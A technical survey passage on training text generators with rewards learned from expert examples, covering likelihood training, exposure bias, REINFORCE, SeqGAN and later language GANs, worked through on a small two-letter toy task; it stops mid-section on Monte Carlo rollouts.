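# Learning Rewards for Text Generation from Expert Examples: Discriminators, Adversarial Ranking and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

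## Text generation as a series of choices, and where a reward could come from

Reward learning from expert examples is a family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical score (the reward) for what it did, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Training a program to write this way requires a means of scoring text, and for most kinds of writing nobody has a formula. But there are examples to learn from, such as letters, summaries and answers by skilled writers. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to turn such examples into a reward. Some train a second model to tell expert texts from generated ones, or to rank the two kinds against each other. Others use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain what the experts wrote.

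### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Researchers call the model being trained the generator or, in reinforcement learning, the policy.

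This loop fits the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with the chosen token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the generator's choice of token. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example that starts from "The color of the sky" and allows two more tokens. The model chooses "is", then "blue", and the episode ends.

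Unlike a robot learning to walk, which has to discover how its legs respond to its motors, a text generator doesn't have to discover what its actions do. But it does face an enormous number of possible texts. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used vocabularies of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which allows between 10^40 and 10^120 different sentences.

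Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which every component is given except the reward. That reward can be sequence-level, meaning one score for the finished text, or token-level, meaning a score for each token as the generator chooses it. *From r to Q* (2024) contrasts treating each token as an action with treating the whole response as a single action. In the second case, only a sequence-level reward makes sense.

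### A task small enough to calculate

Real vocabularies are too large for hand calculation, so a toy task helps. In this task, each text is two letters long, and each letter is "a" or "b". The experts favour some texts over others, while the untrained generator picks each letter by a fair coin toss.

| Text | Experts | Untrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 60% | 25% |
| ba | 30% | 25% |
| aa | 10% | 25% |
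| bb | never | 25% |

The experts choose "a" as the first letter 70% of the time. After an "a" they write "b" six times out of seven, and after a "b" they always write "a". The task is to train the generator so that its probabilities move from those in the right-hand column to those in the middle column.

### Copying the experts

The obvious way to do that is maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the generator so that it gives high probability to each next token of the expert texts. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of an expert text and $\pi_\theta$ the generator with parameters $\theta$, training maximises

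$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

averaged over the expert texts. Developers use this objective to train models on huge general corpora, and they use it again, under the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to adapt a pretrained model to chosen examples. In the toy task it works perfectly. Given ten expert texts in the proportions above, the best solution is to start with "a" 70% of the time and to continue exactly as the experts do. The average log-probability of an expert text rises from −1.39 to −0.90, and no generator can do better on those ten texts.

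During training, the generator always predicts the next token of a text written by an expert. When it writes on its own, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that an early mistake could lead the model into situations it had never seen in training, where further mistakes become likely. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

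As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues randomly replaced some of the true previous tokens with the model's own during training, and did so more often as training went on. On image captions this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the remedy. If the expert sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has already written "I took a walk", the training target for the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice.

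Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over how much exposure bias matters. The argument for concern comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines copy expert behaviour, where maximum-likelihood training is called behaviour cloning. If a generator makes an average error of ε per token on expert text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. For a text of 500 tokens, the upper bound is 500 times the lower. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured where the language model GPT-2 falls in that range. They had it continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages and compared its choices with those of a second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the text's length.

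He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a model either real openings or openings it had written itself, and compared the quality of the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the real openings should have led to much better continuations. The ratio of the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words, with no upward trend. Shuffling the words in the real openings made the continuations 6% to 10% worse, so the measure could detect damage. Even then, the model recovered to some degree and wrote passable text.

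The two experiments measure different things. Arora and colleagues count every departure from a stand-in expert. That stand-in is a language model scoring text unlike its training data, so its scores late in a bad passage may be unreliable. He and colleagues test only whether the resulting text is worse by fairly crude measures.

Later theoretical work partly supports both sides. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the accumulation of errors seen in practice probably comes from the model's architecture, data or optimisation, and is not an inevitable result of next-token prediction. If the class of models being trained contains one that matches the expert exactly, the guarantee on quality does not weaken as texts get longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where no model in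 the class matches the expert, as when a small model copies a much larger one. The error can then grow with length, and no objective that sums token-by-token losses avoids this.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in modern systems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they had models keep a running total over many turns, looking up one number per turn in a list they could see. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. When they planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns fell further. This affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but it did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

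On balance, exposure bias seems real but variable, and it is a weaker reason to abandon maximum likelihood than the papers of 2015 and 2016 suggested. Ranzato and colleagues also objected that likelihood training scores each token by whether it matches the expert's token, while a reader judges the text as a whole. A good paraphrase therefore scores poorly at almost every position. This objection does not depend on how errors accumulate.

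### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning lets the generator write complete texts of its own and learns from their scores. The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for language models. The generator writes a text $y$ in response to a prompt $x$, the text receives a reward $R(x,y)$, and the parameters move in the direction

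$$\bigl(R(x,y)-b(x)\bigr)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sum on the right is the change that would make this text more probable, and the bracket on the left sets the size and sign of that change. The text becomes more likely if its reward exceeds the baseline $b(x)$, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt, and less likely if its reward is below the baseline. The formula doesn't require the reward to be a smooth function of the text, so the reward can be a count, a vote or the output of a computer program.

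*Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) also describes likelihood training as reinforcement learning, in which every text comes from the experts and every reward equals 1. This training does not directly evaluate the texts that the generator writes itself.

Suppose a checker in the toy task gives a reward of 1 to every text except "bb", which gets 0. The untrained generator then averages a reward of 0.75. The table shows how each possible text changes the generator's raw score for "b" as the first letter, before the model converts its scores into probabilities.

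| Text written | Reward | Push on first-letter "b", no baseline | Push with a baseline of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| aa | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| ba | 1 | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Both columns have the same average, and its sign is correct because starting with "b" is risky and the generator should do it less. The baseline changes only the variance, reducing it from 0.172 to 0.031. In the row for "ba", the first letter lowered the chance of passing from 0.75 to 0.5, and the text passed only because of the second letter. REINFORCE still rewards both letters equally because the pair receives a single score. This error averages out, but only over many texts.

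This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse with length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical answer to an easy mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and an answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. REINFORCE gives every token in an answer the same credit, as does GRPO, a widely used related method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a database query that reads from a nonexistent table, "telefone", instead of "phone". The query fails because of that one name, but the whole query is penalized. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, describe the problem as a mismatch between feedback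 on whole texts and training on single tokens, and link it to noisier updates and a need for more samples.

In principle, the right weight for a token is the average reward if the generator produces that token next and then continues as usual. In the toy task, this is 1 after a first "a" and 0.5 after a first "b". Estimating it for real texts takes extra work, such as completing the same unfinished text many times (a Monte Carlo rollout) or training another model to predict the reward.

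A generator that picks at random among 10^40 sentences will almost never produce one that deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a likelihood-trained model and gradually switched to REINFORCE. This beat likelihood training alone on summarisation, translation and image captioning. Likelihood training thus became the usual first stage of methods meant to improve on it.

### Who supplies the score

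Ranzato and colleagues took their reward from a fixed metric, BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in a reference text and penalises texts that are too short. People have to supply the reference texts and the formula. This suits translation, where good translations tend to resemble each other. Lu and colleagues object that BLEU is slow to compute during training and measures only surface overlap, so the generator inherits BLEU's biases. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) noted in *SeqGAN* that a suitable metric may not exist for poems and chatbots.

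A reward can also come from human preferences, which rely less on a formula but take more of people's time. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses, $r_1$ and $r_2$, predicts the choice. The probability of preferring the first response is usually modeled as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the method's popularity to its low cost, since most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Language models now make many of these comparisons in place of people.

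A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For mathematics, people supply problems with known answers, and for code they supply unit tests, small programs that run the code and inspect the result. After that, checking takes little effort. Verifiers drove the rapid progress in reasoning models from 2025 onwards, but they work only on tasks whose answers a program can check, and they provide no information about qualities they don't check. In the toy task, a generator that writes "aa" every time passes every check, although the experts write "aa" only one time in ten.

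Expert demonstrations are finished texts, written by people or by a stronger model, that show what the generator should produce. Sun and van der Schaar consider collecting them from users on a large scale prohibitively expensive. Using texts that already exist, such as published summaries or archived correspondence, avoids the expense of having them written. Demonstrations also contain information that a pass mark doesn't, such as how often the experts choose "ab" over "ba".

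Practitioners currently use demonstrations mostly for supervised fine-tuning and get the rewards for reinforcement learning from other sources. Yang, Jiang and colleagues sort the rewards in use into those learned from preferences or rankings, those computed by rules, and those given by a language model acting as evaluator; demonstrations have no category of their own. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ask whether demonstrations alone could yield an explicit reward. This is difficult because expert texts come with no scores and no bad examples. If "bb" doesn't appear in the ten expert texts, it might be wrong, or it might just not have been written yet, and we can't tell which from those texts alone.

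## A discriminator's verdict as the reward

Expert texts come without bad examples, but a generator in training can supply as many as needed. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated items and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to separate the two kinds of item and shifting the generator towards items that receive a higher probability of being real, so nobody has to write down what makes an item good.

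The early successes of GANs were mostly in images. Text was harder, because a text generator chooses its tokens from a fixed list.

### Why the gradient stops at a token

An image generator computes pixels from random numbers. Every step of the computation is smooth, so a program can work out how a small change in any parameter would alter each pixel, and how that would alter the discriminator's output. The chain rule combines these derivatives into the gradient that training follows. If a slightly bluer sky would raise the discriminator's probability, the next update adjusts the parameters to make the sky slightly bluer.

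With text, the chain of derivatives breaks where the program samples a token. Suppose the untrained generator in the toy task draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "a" if the number is below 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes the letter only if the random number is between 0.50 and 0.51, and then the letter switches from "b" to "a" all at once. The derivative of the letter with respect to the threshold is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so training can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Yu and colleagues describe the same obstacle from the discriminator's side. Its gradient specifies a slight change to a word, but the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to that change.

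*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists three ways around the problem. The generator can output continuous lists of numbers that a program later decodes into words. It can use the Gumbel-softmax, which produces a smooth blend of tokens during training instead of a single choice. It can also be trained with REINFORCE. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, methods that smooth over the choice of token produced very repetitive text that was seldom readable.

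REINFORCE needs only a reward for the finished text, with no gradient through the tokens. SeqGAN (Yu et al., 2016) uses the discriminator's probability that the text is real as this reward.

### What an ideal discriminator outputs

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the experts write the text $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the generator writes it. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of texts from both, and its training maximises

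$$V(D)=\sum_y \bigl[\,p(y)\log D(y)+q(y)\log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $D(y)$ is its output for $y$. An ideal discriminator can set $D(y)$ separately for every text, so it is enough to maximise one term of the sum. Setting the derivative of that term to zero gives

$$\frac{p(y)}{D(y)}-\frac{q(y)}{1-D(y)}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. In the toy task with the untrained generator, the average reward is 0.38, and the rewards are as follows.

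| Text | Experts | Generator | Reward $D^*$ | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 60% | 25% | 0.71 | +0.32 |
| ba | 30% | 25% | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| aa | 10% | 25% | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| bb | never | 25% | 0 | −0.38 |

The pass-or-fail checker of the toy task gave "ab", "ba" and "aa" the same reward. The discriminator ranks them by how often the experts write them, without any scores from the experts. The reward of 0.29 for "aa" means only that the generator currently writes "aa" more often than the experts do, not that "aa" is a poor answer. Once the generator writes it 10% of the time, its reward rises to 0.5.

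The reward therefore has to keep changing as the generator changes. If developers froze the discriminator at the values in the table, the best strategy would be to write "ab" every time, for a reward of 0.71. After retraining on that generator, the discriminator would give "ab" only 0.6/1.6, or 0.38, while "ba" and "aa" would receive 1. The reward would then favour "ba" and "aa", but REINFORCE learns only from texts that the generator actually writes, and this one almost never writes them. A generator therefore falls into mode collapse, in which it produces only a narrow part of the experts' variety, more easily than it recovers from it.

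If the generator matches the experts exactly, every text gets 0.5 and the generator has nothing left to learn. *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that this is the only optimum of the original GAN objective. With an ideal discriminator, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. In the toy task, $V$ starts at −1.10 and would fall to −1.39 at the optimum. SeqGAN's reward differs slightly from the quantity in that proof. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a later work on large models, shows that maximising this reward against an ideal discriminator minimises a related measure, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. The average reward in the toy task would rise from 0.38 to 0.5.

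All this assumes that the discriminator has the true probabilities, but in practice it has only samples. Ten expert texts are enough for a rough estimate of the probabilities when only four texts are possible. When there are 10^40 possible sentences, a generated sentence will almost never match an expert one, and a powerful enough discriminator could memorise the expert sentences and give everything else a score near zero. The scores are useful only if the discriminator learns features that expert texts share.

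### The SeqGAN procedure

SeqGAN's generator is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Its discriminator is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in windows of various lengths, from a single token up to the whole text.

1. The generator trains on the expert texts by maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
2. The generator writes a set of texts, and the discriminator trains to separate them from the expert texts.
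3. The generator writes new texts, the discriminator scores them, and REINFORCE updates the generator. Yu and colleagues call the number of such updates per round the g-steps.
4. The generator writes a fresh set of texts, as many as there are expert texts, and the discriminator trains on both sets for k passes. The number of fresh sets per round is the d-steps.
5. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until the generator converges.

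The discriminator scores only finished texts, so SeqGAN uses Monte Carlo rollouts to estimate the reward for a single token.

Yu and colleagues found that the method depends on the first step, likelihood training. When they cut it to 20 passes over the data, far short of convergence, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and unstably. A nearly random generator writes texts that the discriminator easily recognises, so almost every choice earns the same low reward and none stands out.

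The balance between steps 3 and 4 mattered just as much. With many generator updates and little discriminator training per round, the generator improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. More passes of discriminator training reduced the instability. Training was stable when Yu and colleagues retrained the discriminator immediately after each generator update. Showing the discriminator several fresh sets of generated texts per round also improved the results. Their explanation was that the theory assumes the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update.

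Lu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SeqGAN, later described the opposite danger. A discriminator much stronger than the generator scores every generated text close to zero, and the generator stops learning. They illustrated this with two hypothetical discriminators that rank five sentences in the same order, from fluent to scrambled. One scores the scrambled sentences between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other scores them at a ten-billionth or less. The generator learns much faster from the first.

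So SeqGAN needs a discriminator that is accurate, but not so accurate that it gives all the generator's texts the same score. In the toy task, the ideal discriminator meets both conditions only because the generator and the experts write mostly the same texts.

### Tests on synthetic sequences, poems and speeches

To measure quality exactly, Yu and colleagues replaced the human experts with an artificial one. They took an LSTM with random parameters, which they called the oracle, and had it write 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. These were the expert texts. The oracle is itself a language model, so it assigns a probability to any sequence that another generator writes. Each trained generator wrote 100,000 sequences, and the researchers computed the oracle loss,

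$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim G_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log G_{\text{oracle}}(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr]$$

which is low when the generator, $G_\theta$, writes sequences that the oracle would be likely to write.

| Method | Oracle loss |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Likelihood training | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| REINFORCE with BLEU as reward | 8.946 |
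| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

SeqGAN improves on likelihood training by about a quarter as much as likelihood training improves on random tokens. Likelihood training had levelled off after about 150 passes over the data, so longer training would not have closed the gap. SeqGAN also did better than the same algorithm with BLEU in place of the discriminator, which suggested that a learned reward could work better than a fixed formula.

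Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on Chinese quatrains, which have four lines and twenty characters in all. They trained on 16,394 of these poems, then asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems: 20 real ones, 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a likelihood-trained generator. The experts attributed 42% of the likelihood-trained generator's poems to people, 54% of SeqGAN's, and 60% of the real ones. SeqGAN appeared to close most of the gap to human poetry, but the experts' judgments are a rough measure, since they attributed 40% of the real poems to machines.

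The gain was smaller on 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, where BLEU-4 rose from 0.416 to 0.427. On 695 folk tunes encoded as sequences of piano keys, BLEU-4 rose from 0.921 to 0.941.

### How the oracle loss rewards mode collapse

None of these tests measures variety, so a generator that always produces the same good sentence gets a perfect score. The experts judged whether each poem was real, and BLEU measures only overlap with reference texts.

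The oracle loss has the same weakness. In the toy task, a generator that imitates the experts perfectly has an oracle loss of 0.90. A collapsed generator that writes "ab" every time scores much better, with a loss of $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51.

Yu and colleagues took the idea for the metric from *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015), which starts from how researchers evaluate generators in practice: they draw samples and look at them. It proposes a divergence as an idealised measure of what such an observer sees,

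$$\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\bigl[\log P(y)\bigr]-H(Q)$$

where $Q$ is the generator's distribution, $P$ the true one, and $H(Q)$ the entropy of the generator, a measure of how widely it spreads its output. The first term is the oracle loss. The 2015 paper points out that a model could optimise that term by always producing the single most likely output, and the entropy term guards against this. In the toy task the full divergence is 0 for the perfect generator and 0.51 for the collapsed one, which is the right order. SeqGAN's metric keeps the first term and drops the second.

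This matters more because adversarial training reduces variety. Lu and colleagues list mode collapse as one of SeqGAN's two major problems, along with the vanishing signal from a strong discriminator. They trace it to REINFORCE, which keeps raising the probability of tokens the discriminator scores highly. They also observed that SeqGAN drifts towards short texts, which are easier to get right.

Other groups nonetheless adopted the metric, and the reported oracle loss kept falling. RankGAN reached 8.25, LeakGAN 7.04, and a method based on inverse reinforcement learning 6.91.

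### The temperature sweep

Lowering the sampling temperature also makes a generator's output more typical and less varied, and it requires no training. The temperature is a number α by which the sampling program divides the generator's raw scores before the generator converts them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Close to 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token. In the toy task, lowering the temperature of a generator that has learned the experts' probabilities perfectly has the following effect.

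| Temperature | ab | ba | aa | Oracle loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 0.66 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) changed only the sampling temperature of a likelihood-trained generator on SeqGAN's synthetic task. At temperature 1, its oracle loss was 9.40, worse than any of the GANs. At 0.4 the loss was 5.50 and at 0.001 it was 4.58, far below the best result that any adversarial method had reported in two years of progress on this metric. At 0.001, however, the generator wrote the same sequence over and over.

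The metric couldn't establish whether likelihood training was better, so the researchers proposed a different comparison. Each generator produces samples at many temperatures, and measuring quality and variety at each temperature gives a curve for that generator. If one generator's curve lies on the better side of another's everywhere, it offers better quality at any level of variety a user wants.

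To make the comparison fair, they built their own adversarial generator, based on SeqGAN, with optional improvements from several later papers, including a learned baseline, rewards at each step, and an entropy bonus. They ran 300 trials to find its best configuration for each dataset. The likelihood-trained generator used the same code with the adversarial part turned off, and only a sixth as many trials. This setup was more favorable to the GAN than using its original implementations, most of which they found so prone to extreme mode collapse that the published results were hard to reproduce.

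On the synthetic task, the oracle loss measured quality, and the probability that the generator gave to held-out sequences measured variety, since a collapsed generator gives them almost no probability. Likelihood training was better across the whole range. On sentences from news articles, the first measures were BLEU for quality and Self-BLEU for variety. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between a generator's own sentences, so a high value means repetition. These are some of the results for sequences of up to five words.

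| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At this temperature, the likelihood-trained generator beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's sentences are more varied than the likelihood-trained generator's but much less like news, so comparing those two requires the full curve across temperatures. On that curve, likelihood training does better than every GAN that used reinforcement learning.

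Caccia and colleagues found that BLEU is a poor measure of news writing, since a generator's sentences were often incoherent even when their BLEU score matched that of real text. They therefore repeated the comparison using language models. To measure quality, they trained one on real news and used it to score the generated sentences. To measure variety, they trained another on the generated sentences and used it to score real news. This second model gives real news poor scores if the generated sentences cover only a few topics or phrasings. The result was the same as with BLEU, and it also held when they replaced temperature with other ways of trading variety for quality, such as discarding sentences to which the generator assigned low probability.

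In Caccia and colleagues' training runs, the generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage began. The best adversarial configurations had the longest likelihood training and the smallest learning rate afterwards, so they changed the likelihood-trained model least. Caccia and colleagues left open whether the GAN learns anything useful beyond this loss of entropy, but one of their side experiments suggests that it learned little. They trained a discriminator on a fixed generator's output and used its scores to filter that output. Even the best discriminator from 100 trials barely changed the balance between quality and variety.

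They also concluded that the difficulties of training a GAN on discrete tokens did more damage on these tasks than exposure bias, which had been the main argument for adversarial training. If exposure bias were the main cause of bad text, likelihood training should have lost most clearly on longer texts such as news sentences, but it won there too. This conclusion seems right for the systems they tested, which were small recurrent networks writing single sentences without a prompt. It doesn't follow that a discriminator's score can never be a good reward.

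### Training without the likelihood stage

If the best GANs barely move from the likelihood solution, the likelihood stage may be holding them back. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) removed that stage. Its system, ScratchGAN, starts from random parameters and learns only from the discriminator. SeqGAN had failed under much milder conditions, because a near-random generator's texts all receive about the same low score.

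ScratchGAN's discriminator scores the text after every token by outputting the probability $D$ that the text so far comes from a real sentence. The reward is $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. Even a generator that writes nonsense may produce a plausible first two words, and it now gets credit for them. The researchers also used batches of 512 or more sentences to average out the noise in REINFORCE, and regularised the discriminator to limit its memorisation of the training data. Of these changes, the larger batches helped most.

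Training was stable. Fifty runs from different random starting points gave nearly identical results, and none showed mode collapse. ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the Fréchet embedding distance, for both news and Wikipedia sentences. This metric uses a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measures how far the distribution of generated sentences is from that of real ones.

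Likelihood training did better on other measures. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each position in a real text, so lower is better. On news it was 42 for likelihood training and 154 for ScratchGAN. The language-model scores that Caccia and colleagues had introduced also suggested that likelihood training gave more varied sentences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues rightly pointed out that both measures favour models trained by likelihood, but they had selected ScratchGAN's best version by its Fréchet distance and the likelihood model's by its perplexity, so each model did better on the measure used to select it. ScratchGAN's sentences do not read well, and one includes the words "our job quickly learn the shape and get on that way".

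ScratchGAN showed that a discriminator alone can train a network to write roughly grammatical English, which nobody had done before for word-by-word generation. It did not show that this is a better way to train one. It also needed a lot of expert text, about 300,000 news sentences or nearly four million from Wikipedia. On small datasets such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English, the discriminator quickly overfitted to the training texts.

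### Discriminators with pretrained knowledge

By 2020, developers had models that had already read large amounts of text, and two groups tried them as both generator and discriminator.

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) first examined what a discriminator learns. They used T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, to summarise news articles, sampling some summaries at temperature 0 and others at temperature 1. They trained a separate discriminator on each kind of summary, then tested each discriminator on both kinds. The table gives the discriminators' average probability that a person wrote the summary.

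| Discriminator trained on | Human summaries | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Each discriminator recognises the kind of machine text it was trained on and classifies the other kind as human writing. SeqGAN and its successors trained their discriminators on text sampled at temperature 1. But people who use a summariser usually want its most likely output, which such a discriminator can hardly recognise as machine text. A reward that is wrong on such output can easily make the final summaries worse.

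Scialom and colleagues therefore drew the training samples for both the discriminator and the generator at a low temperature. In their best version, most samples came from nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. Sampling this way distorts the REINFORCE average, because some texts appear more often than they would under the generator's probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied each text's update by the ratio of its probability under the generator to its probability under the altered sampling. They also kept some older generated texts in the discriminator's training data so that it would still recognise them.

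The ColdGAN experiments covered summarisation and writing questions about a given passage. On questions, T5-small had a BLEU-4 score of 19.65 with likelihood training, 18.84 with adversarial training at temperature 1, and 20.55 with ColdGAN. On summaries, the corresponding scores on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a human reference, were 40.37, 36.42 and 40.61. ColdGAN improved BART, a larger model with 400 million parameters, by less on questions (22.68 to 23.05) and by about the same amount on summaries (40.90 to 41.12).

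The gains are small, but they held up over ten runs, and lower temperature can't explain them. At test time, both generators picked the most likely continuations, so the likelihood-trained one already had the full benefit of a low temperature. ColdGAN also came out ahead along the whole curve in the sweep on news sentences, apparently the first GAN to do so on this task.

Three English speakers rated the fluency of the questions from 1 to 5. ColdGAN scored 4.36, likelihood training 3.80, and the human questions 3.66. Relevance hardly changed, and ColdGAN scored slightly lower on whether the passage answered the question. Scialom and colleagues suggest that the human questions scored lower on fluency because people write more informally and make more grammatical mistakes. But if the aim is to match the experts, a generator that writes much more polished text than they do has not met it.

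*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) combines a GPT-2 generator with a discriminator built on RoBERTa, a pretrained model for analysing text. The discriminator compares an expert text and a generated text for the same prompt and gives each a probability of being the real one, with the two probabilities adding up to 1. The generated text's probability is its reward. The generator learns by PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the generator. At first, 30% of its training texts are expert texts with a fixed high reward, which works much like mixing in some likelihood training.

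Wu and colleagues had crowd workers compare the output with that of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood. For each task, five workers judged each of 100 samples.

| Task | TextGAIL better | Likelihood training better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
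| Ending for a given story | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the differences on the last two tasks are statistically significant. With a prompt, the discriminator can learn to check whether a text fits the prompt, which is more useful than learning whether an isolated sentence looks real. The prompts also add variety, so a generator that narrows its range loses less. TextGAIL kept its advantage on these two tasks when both generators wrote only their most likely continuations, and its output was then more varied than the other generator's.

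Wu and colleagues tested whether the discriminator had learned anything about what makes sense by having it choose the sensible ending of a short story from two candidates. It was right 79.1% of the time without any training on that test. The fine-tuned GPT-2, choosing the ending to which it assigned a higher probability, was right 69.6% of the time. A discriminator that had gone through the same adversarial training without RoBERTa's pretraining was right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Nearly all of the discriminator's ability to judge stories therefore depended on pretraining, and the expert examples mainly trained it to apply what it had already learned.

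Pretraining alone was not enough. When Wu and colleagues put pretrained models into the original SeqGAN procedure, training diverged, and perplexity ended at 140, compared with about 15 for TextGAIL. Removing PPO or the expert texts from the generator's training had a similar effect. Replacing the paired comparison with an ordinary discriminator that sees one text at a time did less harm but still lowered BLEU-2 from 16.2 to 13.7.

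The 2018 conclusion against language GANs thus applied to discriminators that had to learn English from the same examples they were judging. These experiments are now dated, since their largest generator had 400 million parameters. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) have since rerun the comparison with large language models in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, and likelihood training was still ahead on one of their tasks.

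## Turning a score for the whole text into a signal for each token

SeqGAN's discriminator scores only finished texts, so the credit assignment problem remains. In the toy task, the untrained generator's "ba" scores 0.16 above average. Plain REINFORCE credits both letters with that 0.16, although "b" was a poor first letter.

### Monte Carlo rollouts

A Monte Carlo rollout completes an unfinished text by sampling. To value the token $y_t$, Yu and colleagues keep the text up to and including that token, let the generator finish it $N$ times, and average the discriminator's scores for the finished versions:

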